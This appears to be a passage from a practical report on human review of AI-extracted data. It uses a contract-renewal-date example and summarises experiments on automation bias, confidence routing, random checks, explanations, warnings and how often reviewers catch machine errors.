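*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates by sorting them into 200 groups and using the share of true statements in each group as the calibrated probability.

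In a first round with 1,501 participants, those who saw a machine probability below 33% or above 69% did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. When the probability was near 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the machine could do no better than chance. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly | Average human time per statement |
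|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73.3% | None |
| People, without the machine's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the machine's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

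Routing was more accurate than the machine alone or people alone, and it took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Showing people the machine's probability on the uncertain statements made almost no difference.

The benefit shrinks as machines improve. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and its advantage over the machine alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The projection assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's in 2024. The participants were lay people, and specialists might add more.

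Other attempts to raise accuracy through routing have gained little, including the one with GPT-5-mini described earlier. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human or AI sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than with the better source alone. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and one of the models was wrong, but the confidence measures did not show which questions those were. Shi and colleagues chose tasks because they were hard for models, so routine documents may be easier to route.

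These results suggest that routing is more likely to save the office time than to improve accuracy. It could also improve accuracy if the routed dates go to someone with better information, such as the contract manager.

### Confident errors and random checks

A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to people will miss the machine's confident errors. Agarwal and colleagues' projection for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a rough idea of how many there could be. About 13 of every 100 statements would still be wrong. People would make roughly five of these errors, and the other eight would be among the statements the machine decided alone. The true number is probably lower, because 12 of 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

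When the office's model misses an amendment, several signals can fail to flag the error at once. The model reports high confidence, repeated runs and a second model give the same answer, and the contract looks simple. Nobody in the office gains by challenging the date either, unlike traders in a prediction market, whose objections can send an automatic result to human voters.

The remedy is to check a random sample of released dates, whatever their scores. If 2% of released dates are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong date. The reviewer has to look for amendments independently, for example by asking the supplier, because someone who sees only the passages the machine retrieved will probably make the same mistake.

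Random checks also show how often the machine is wrong about dates it gave with high confidence. Normal reviews can't show this because they cover only the low-confidence dates. The high-confidence errors that reviewers find at random may have something in common. If several involve one supplier whose amendments refer only to "the Agreement", the office can send all of that supplier's contracts to a person.

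### When the documents or the machine change

A threshold that was safe on last year's documents may not be safe on this year's. Suppose the machine gives dates from amended contracts the same confidence scores as dates from plain ones, but gets 20% of the dates wrong in amended contracts and 2% in plain ones. When one contract in ten has an amendment, 3.8% of released dates are wrong. If renegotiation raises the share of amended contracts to three in ten, 7.4% are wrong, even though the machine, its scores and the threshold have not changed.

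Rules about the type of item can also fail on unfamiliar material. In Lai and colleagues' toxic-comment experiment, combining the workers' rules with the program worked better than the program alone or simple keyword filters when the program's training data matched the comments. When the program was trained on comments from a different source, the rules still improved its precision, but the keyword filters alone did better than the combination.

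If the documents change slowly, the office can recalibrate by rebuilding the calibration table with recent contracts, including some from the random checks. The sample has to be large enough to show the change. In the example above, 100 random checks would find about four errors before the renegotiation and seven after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 checks, they would find about 11 and 22, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

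Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, so the office needs a new pilot when a supplier updates its model or when the office buys a company with its own contract templates. A jump in the share of dates that fall below the threshold can give early warning of such a change, but the released dates may be wrong even if that share stays steady. Until a rule has passed a new pilot, the office should send the affected contracts to its reviewers.

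## How many machine errors people catch

The break-even example assumed that the office's reviewers correct 70% of the wrong dates they see. Most experiments have found lower detection rates, and the rate varies with the kind of error and probably with how often errors occur.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make with a machine's output, both of which automation bias can cause. A commission error is accepting a wrong output, such as a renewal date that is a year too late. An omission error is missing something, such as an amendment, because the machine did not flag it.

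### Students with a fallible flight aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited test of both errors in 1999. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, a program announced these events and said which button to press. The researchers warned them that the program could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

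The flights contained 100 events. The aid was right on 88, gave no instruction on six and gave a false instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events for which it gave no instruction, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six false instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no comparable figure for them.

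Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But a student who followed the aid every time would have got 88 right. Students with the aid caught an average of 5.6 of its 12 errors (47%) but responded incorrectly to about five of the 88 events that it got right, so their own judgment added less than one correct response in 100.

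On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six silent events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. A second person made no measurable difference, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not help measurably either. Only training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them helped. Students who had this training followed 2.59 false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many silent events. In the office, then, a second clerk's initials beside a date are weak evidence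 of a second check.

### Why people miss errors in plain view

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and attributed both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In Skitka's experiment, the moving target needed constant attention, but the gauges usually did not because the aid announced most events. A clerk who checks dates between phone calls is in a similar position.

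The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency. Automation bias also affected teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Skitka's follow-up is consistent with this, since students still followed more than two of the six false instructions even after the training that worked.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes three ways a person can come to accept a wrong answer. The person may not look at the evidence, may look at it without taking it in, or may notice the contradiction and trust the machine anyway. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while a program diagnosed its faults. To verify most diagnoses, a participant had to open two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. This let the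 researchers see which readings each participant had looked at.

In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the participants who had opened every reading they needed made the error. People who had never seen the program fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnosis without checking it.

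The share of machine errors that a person corrects is the product of three rates. Suppose a clerk opens the contract for 80% of wrong dates, notices the error in 75% of those cases, and corrects 90% of the errors they notice. The clerk then corrects 54% of all the wrong dates. Opening every contract would raise this to about 68%, while correcting every noticed error would raise it only to 60%.

Specialist knowledge helps people notice machine errors, but specialists still miss some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct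 and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between each pair of figures probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the higher figure. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots showed a similar pattern when responding to ice on the aircraft. An aid improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as locating the ice.

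### Checking values that an AI has extracted

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on the same kind of table.

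The share of errors that people caught depended heavily on the type of error.

| Planted error | Share caught | Similar error in the office |
|---|---|---|
| A miscopied number, for example with two digits confused | 82% | 2082 instead of 2028 |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% | The contract's start date instead of its renewal date |
| A number that does not count under the rules of the task | 31% | The last day of the old term, when the office records the first day of the new one |

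The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants had what they needed to catch the third type of error. They also did badly on a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know how companies report emissions from purchased electricity, with only 21% accepting it.

An office therefore needs to know which errors its own machine makes before it can apply a detection rate from such a study. If one error in ten is a miscopied number, three in ten come from the wrong place in the document, and six in ten break a rule, these figures give an overall detection rate of about 50%. A newer machine that no longer miscopies numbers would make fewer errors, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

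Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer wrong suggestions and fewer right ones, so extra effort seems to discourage people from overruling the machine in either case. The effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for other participant characteristics.

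Offering the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, made no difference. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or that people were already doing their best. The second explanation fits the timings, since participants averaged 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. More pay or more time would probably not help someone who misunderstands the rule.

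Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. But the experiment favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so someone who rejected every suggestion would have been right 57% of the time. With a machine that gets 1% of dates wrong, equally sceptical reviewers could introduce more errors than they removed, so an office should be cautious about choosing reviewers for their dislike of AI.

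### Doctors checking drafted messages

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes another study, a simulation in which 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One mistyped the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

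At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error. Five caught the diabetic emergency, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so many others must have edited the message but left the error in place. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone checked a draft carefully.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The study was small and used fictitious patients. The article mentions no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it is unclear how many of these errors doctors would have made without the drafts. A doctor writing from scratch would be unlikely to have copied a misspelt medicine name, but might well have missed the blood clot.

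### When errors are rare

All these experiments contained far more errors than a good machine would make. The machine was wrong on 12 of 100 events in Skitka's first experiment, 4 of 18 patient messages, 12 of the last 40 mammograms and 4 of the 7 scored emissions tables. If the office's machine gets 1% of dates wrong, a clerk who checks 100 dates a day will see one error a day on average, and none on many days.

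Evidence on rare errors comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a bag. Most laboratory studies used to include a target in at least half of the images. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare and found that people became far more likely to miss them, a result known as the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

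The effect also appears in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session.

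A target can also be rare compared with the other targets people are looking for. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a clerk might learn to catch the machine's usual mistake of confusing start and renewal dates, but miss the one contract in a thousand where an amendment shortened the renewal period.

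When targets are rare, people search less and need more evidence before they report one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are useful to an office with an accurate machine. If rare errors lowered its reviewers' detection rate from 70% to 40%, they would miss twice as many errors. But if their false corrections also fell from 2% to 0.5% of correct dates, the break-even error rate would still fall slightly, from 4.2% to 3.7%.

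The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. If so, the effect should be weaker for errors that are easy to spot.

### Does the effect carry over to checking text?

The closest test with text is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human*, which studied whether people miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. According to Kaspersky, a security company, 33 students took part, and 1%, 5% or 20% of each student's emails had a malicious attachment. The students spotted a smaller share of attacks when attacks were rarer. The decline was roughly logarithmic, which means that detection falls by about as much when the share of emails with attacks drops from 20% to 5% as when it drops from 5% to 1.25%. People would therefore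 keep getting worse at spotting the remaining attacks as an already accurate filter improved.

This was a small study of students, and spotting a dangerous attachment is different from judging whether a summary matches its source. Direct tests of the prevalence effect with extracted facts or summaries are hard to find. Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three suggestions participants saw were all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on later answers. But everyone then saw the same high share of errors, so this result is weak evidence about a machine that is almost always right.

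In office work, the size of the effect probably depends on how the reviewer checks. A clerk who skims a folder for amendments is doing a kind of visual search and can stop looking too soon. The effect should be smaller for a clerk who works out every date from the contract before seeing the machine's answer, because the steps are the same whether errors are common or rare.

Like the prevalence effect, complacency of the kind seen in Schuler's pooled experiments can lead people to catch a smaller share of errors as a machine becomes more reliable. Suppose the office's machine gets 10% of its 10,000 dates wrong and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, leaving 200. The office then buys a machine that gets only 1% wrong, but reviewers now catch only 30% of the errors, leaving 70. Ignoring false corrections, the office has fewer wrong dates than before, but it would expect only 20 if it assumed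 that reviewers still caught 80% of errors.

With the better machine, less of the accuracy depends on people. In this example, reviewers removed 800 errors from the first machine's work and only 30 from the better one's, for the same number of checks. If the better machine later starts failing on a new type of contract, reviewers used to finding few errors may be slow to notice.

### What people say about their checking

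People often say they check more thoroughly than experiments suggest they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a later questionnaire, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

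A survey of ordinary users also suggests that checking is common. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They used an open question to ask whether people checked AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

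Only 25% of respondents described comparing the result with another source, such as a website, although others may have done so without mentioning it. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach can fail when the only errors are hard to spot. For instance, a renewal date that is one year late looks ordinary.

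One respondent had checked results at first but had become "more trusting" with use. Another said of checking, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Skipping the check can be reasonable for a recipe or a joke, and several people said they used AI only for unimportant tasks.

The survey does not contradict the experiments, because it asked whether people check, not how many errors they find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or try to verify it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies of wrong AI answers that the paper reviews measured reliance, but few measured doubt, and some used people's own reports in place of observed behaviour. The office can't estimate its detection rate by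 asking clerks how carefully they check, so it needs to test them on dates whose correct values it already knows.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a machine may also get worse at doing the task without it. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT study of 67 people who judged pairs of news headlines and images over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy without help on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving even as their performance fell.

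The study is a warning, but other organisations can't rely on its figures because it covered one month, used about 50 validated news items and focused on people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Conner-Simons mentions no comparison group that spent the month without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items may explain part of the decline. The effect also seemed to depend on how the chatbot behaved. Chatbots that asked guiding questions slowed people down at first, but their users later did better at detection on their own than people whose chatbots simply gave the answer.

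In a laboratory experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared students who managed faults in a life-support system by themselves with students who had one of three aids. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the third aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three. Doing part of the work seems to help people keep the skill, but it does not make them check the machine more carefully.

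Reviewers need skill even if the machine is always available, because they can correct a wrong date only by working out the right one themselves. The office's present clerks learned to read renewal clauses by entering thousands of dates. Their successors may only ever approve dates the machine has entered, and could find it hard to tell when an amendment has changed one. If some of them regularly work out dates from contracts without seeing the machine's answers, they get practice, and the office gets a current human error rate to compare with the machine's.

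## Setting up the check so that errors are found

The share of wrong dates a clerk catches depends partly on what the office shows them and asks them to do. A clerk who only reads a date and clicks "approve" cannot tell if it is wrong. They need to compare it with evidence that the machine did not select.

### Checking one contract

In the opening example, a 2023 amendment cut a contract's renewal periods from two years to one. Without the amendment, the machine gives the next renewal date as 1 March 2028. A clerk can check this date in six steps.

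1. State the claim. The clerk writes down the date and the facts it depends on, which are the start date, the length of the first term, the length of each renewal and the absence of later changes.
2. Open the source. The clerk opens the signed contract itself, because a summary or extract from the machine could repeat the machine's mistake.
3. Find the passage. The clerk reads the renewal clause and any definitions or other clauses it refers to.
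4. Compare. The clerk works out the date from the clause and gets 1 March 2028, the same as the machine.
5. Record the result. The clerk notes the page and that the contract supports the date. The form should also have separate entries for a contract that contradicts the date and one that does not settle it.
6. Search for what may be missing. The clerk looks through the supplier's folder and the contract manager's list of amendments, finds the 2023 amendment, and repeats the comparison with it. The correct date is 1 March 2027.

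A clerk who worked carefully but stopped after step five would have approved the wrong date. The clerk should also record where they searched, because an empty folder is weaker evidence that there are no amendments than confirmation from the supplier.

Marking a date as wrong should take no more effort than approving it, since Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer values when they had to type a correction. The clerk could flag the date with one click and enter the correct date later.

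### The whole document, passages or an explanation

Opening every contract takes time, so many products show the reviewer something shorter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in an experiment with 162 people in the United States. Participants checked 15 answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had produced the wrong answers by asking the model for plausible but incorrect ones.

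One group had the whole article. Another had only the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and the question. The last group had only an explanation from a language model, which the instructions described as a different AI that would check the answer.

| What participants saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Workload (0 to 20) |
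|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% | 85.7% | 11.6 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% | 83.1% | 9.7 |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 98% | 80.8% | 9.5 |

The shares of wrong answers caught and right answers accepted are estimates based on each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming that exactly 30% of its answers were wrong. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.

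Both shortcuts saved time and reduced workload, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people with explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. Overall accuracy does not reflect this because most answers were right, so someone who accepted nearly everything still scored well. People with passages were more likely to reject right answers, and rejected about one in six. Irons and colleagues suggest they may have done so when the passages were not enough to confirm an answer.

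The explanations also raised people's trust in the system that produced the answers, although the people who saw them trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. The model had instructions to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Explanations that always defended the answer might have done more harm.

For short answers, such as a place name, the kind of support made no measurable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the whole article were more accurate than those given explanations. A renewal date is short, but working it out can mean combining several clauses, so it may be closer to a list or summary.

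The best format for the office depends on what happens after a clerk rejects a date. Suppose the machine gets 5% of the 10,000 dates wrong and the clerks perform like these participants. With the whole contract, they would catch about 370 of the 500 wrong dates and reject about 870 correct ones. With an explanation, they would catch about 200 wrong dates and reject about 180 correct ones. If every correct date they rejected became a wrong entry, the calendar would contain about 1,000 wrong dates with the whole contract and about 480 with an explanation.

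If a second clerk settled every rejection correctly, about 130 wrong dates would remain when the first clerk was shown the whole contract, compared with 300 when the first clerk was shown an explanation. At $200 per wrong date, showing the whole contract would prevent about $33,000 in errors, but it would require about 57 more hours of first checks and 850 more second checks. These figures are only illustrative, since clerks who rarely saw an error would probably reject fewer dates, both right and wrong.

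The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professional reviewers might rely less on explanations than they did. The researchers also excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the material. Every answer came from a single article, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a missing document. Software that chose passages by matching the machine's answer would probably show the clerk the old renewal clause and could easily leave out the amendment.

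### Explanations that a reader can check

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument about why explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone. A person improves on the machine only by accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. An explanation helps with this only if it lets the person verify the answer, and most do not. For example, "The contract renews every two years, so the next date is 1 March 2028" is clear and accurately describes the machine's calculation, but it gives the clerk no way to discover the amendment.

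Zhu and colleagues propose a measure called error verifiability for how well explanations support this kind of checking. A reviewer first judges an answer without the explanation. Then the same reviewer or another one judges it with the explanation. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the machine was right and whether the first judgment was right. Each group has a share of judgments made with the explanation that were correct, and the score is the average of these four shares. The table shows invented results for the office.

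| Machine's date | Judgment without the explanation | Correct judgments with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Missed the error | 20% |
| Wrong | Caught the error | 60% |
| Right | Doubted the date | 90% |
| Right | Accepted the date | 98% |

The score is (20 + 60 + 90 + 98) / 4, or 67%. A clerk who approved every date would score 50%, the same as guessing, even if the machine were right 90% of the time. The separate rows are more useful to the office than the average. The explanation helps clerks accept right dates, but it also leads them to approve an additional 40% of the wrong dates, which they would have caught without it.

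In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The drop could easily be due to chance, but the reasoning showed no sign of helping. Larger tests used language models as reviewers, whose judgments agreed only moderately with the students'.

In those tests, the most accurate of the seven models tended to score lowest on how verifiable their explanations were, mainly because reviewers did worse on their wrong answers. Training one model on examples of preferred answers also made reviewers less likely to recognise its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. Of the wrong answers they had missed without seeing the model's reasoning, reviewers caught 72% with the reasoning before this training and 60% after it. The models date from 2025 or earlier,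 but the results suggest that an office using a more accurate model may have fewer errors to find and more convincing explanations for those that remain.

Adding outside information consistently helped, but rewording the explanations or making their expressed confidence more realistic did not. For mathematics, this meant comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions, using an external fact-check. The office could do the same by listing every document in the supplier's folder beside the date and marking the ones the machine had used. The clerk could then see an amendment that the machine had not used.

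Pointing to evidence can also make people too trusting. *HoT*, a method that highlights the facts supporting a model's answer, sped up checking in a 2025 test with 63 students, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve decisions. Very technical and very simple explanations could both increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more effort into verification made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations.

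### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A clerk who works out the date before seeing the machine's answer cannot simply copy it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining human and machine judgment. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the machine's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the machine answer independently, and a human approves the final choice. The independent arrangement was more accurate, even when the advice came with explanations. The comparison with explained advice covered more than 50,000 human choices, and the only exception was where people did no better than a coin flip.

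According to the paper, the usual arrangement did worse because people could not tell right advice from wrong well enough and followed the advice too seldom overall. Making them more suspicious would therefore have addressed neither problem. Simply showing people more of the machine's answers has a similar weakness, since those who saw a model's two best answers in Xu and colleagues' study gained mainly by adopting right suggestions.

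Answering before seeing the AI's answer offers less protection if the same person can revise their answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave estimates both on their own and with AI advice. With the advice, their estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, whether this made them better or worse. The shift seemed larger under time pressure.

A clerk who correctly reads a contract's date as 2027 may change it after seeing that the machine recorded 2028. The office should therefore save the clerk's first answer and, if it differs from the machine's, show both dates to a second person without saying which came from the machine. This check takes about as long as doing the work without a machine, so the office may want to reserve it for amended or expensive contracts.

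Showing the evidence before the answer takes less work. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for food scientists. Six researchers with food science experience tried it, and some used it to trace discrepancies back to the evidence or to the way the system had interpreted a term. The study was too small to show whether they caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

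Missing evidence is hard to notice. When someone asked an earlier version of the system why spinach is good for gout, it recognised gout as a search term but not spinach. The only sign of this in the table of search terms was that spinach had no row. Lee and colleagues conclude that people cannot verify information that is missing from both the search results and their own knowledge.

### Questions that make people stop and think

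Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about an answer before they can go on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective steps frustrating. Zhu and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that these steps reduce overreliance but do not make people better at relying on AI only when it is right.

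Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question on 214 people who reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and rejected the smallest share of good ones. They did measurably better than the group given "what if" questions, but not measurably better than the group given no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, put the assumptions group last. The paper nevertheless describes the two analyses as consistent, so the results of one may have been coded in reverse. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either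 kind of question. Participants rated the two kinds together as the most helpful, but the combination did not measurably improve their accuracy.

A question about a specific weakness may work better than a general request to think critically. For a renewal date, the form could include the question "Which amendments did you look for, and where?" A clerk cannot answer this honestly without searching, but the office would have to test whether the question helps clerks find more errors.

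### Warnings

A warning takes much less effort than an extra step. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants decided whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells, while a supposed AI suggested an answer. The suggestion was wrong for 10 of 60 samples, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour.

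In the first experiment, some participants were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. The later experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | People | With a warning about errors | Without it |
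|---|---|---|---|
| Told that 20% of recommendations were wrong | 175 | 13% | 29% |
| General warning | 198 | 17% | 30% |
| General warning, repeated | 243 | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, those who read "80% correct" misclassified 20% of these samples, a rate not measurably different from that of either other group. The benefit of "20% wrong" over no information was clear only in the second half of the assisted samples. In the third experiment, there was no measurable benefit while the AI was giving advice, and a group without AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples.

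The warnings did not seem to make people suspicious of everything. When the AI was right, people in all the assisted groups gave the wrong answer only about 1 to 2% of the time. However, they could easily judge the advice because the sample was on the screen beside it. A clerk looking at a date in a calendar would have to open the contract to judge whether the date was right.

People can also know how often a machine errs without knowing when. In the first experiment, people without accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. The office would help clerks more by warning them that the machine often misses amendments that do not name the supplier. Clerks would then know where to look, much as training on specific kinds of error helped some of Skitka's students.

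The warnings may also have helped people when they later worked without the AI. In the third experiment, unwarned people still misclassified 24% of the samples on which the AI had misled them, compared with 15% of warned people and 6% of those who had never used it. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that a warning stops people from learning a machine's mistakes.

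### Marking uncertain parts of an answer

A program can mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. Participants could follow links in the model's answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word.

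| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays measurably improved accuracy. Marking each word made people agree with the model more often, by a similar amount for right and wrong answers. Marking each step left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it alone.

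Models are often confident when they are wrong, for instance when an amendment is missing, so a clerk who checks only the parts marked as uncertain can miss errors. The marks could still help clerks decide where to start, as some participants reported, as long as they also check the unmarked parts.

The wording of uncertainty can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

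### What makes checking hard in practice

Participants in most of these experiments had the evidence close at hand. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools of their choice for their own work, then interviewed them. The study recorded where the researchers' checks failed but did not measure how many errors they caught.

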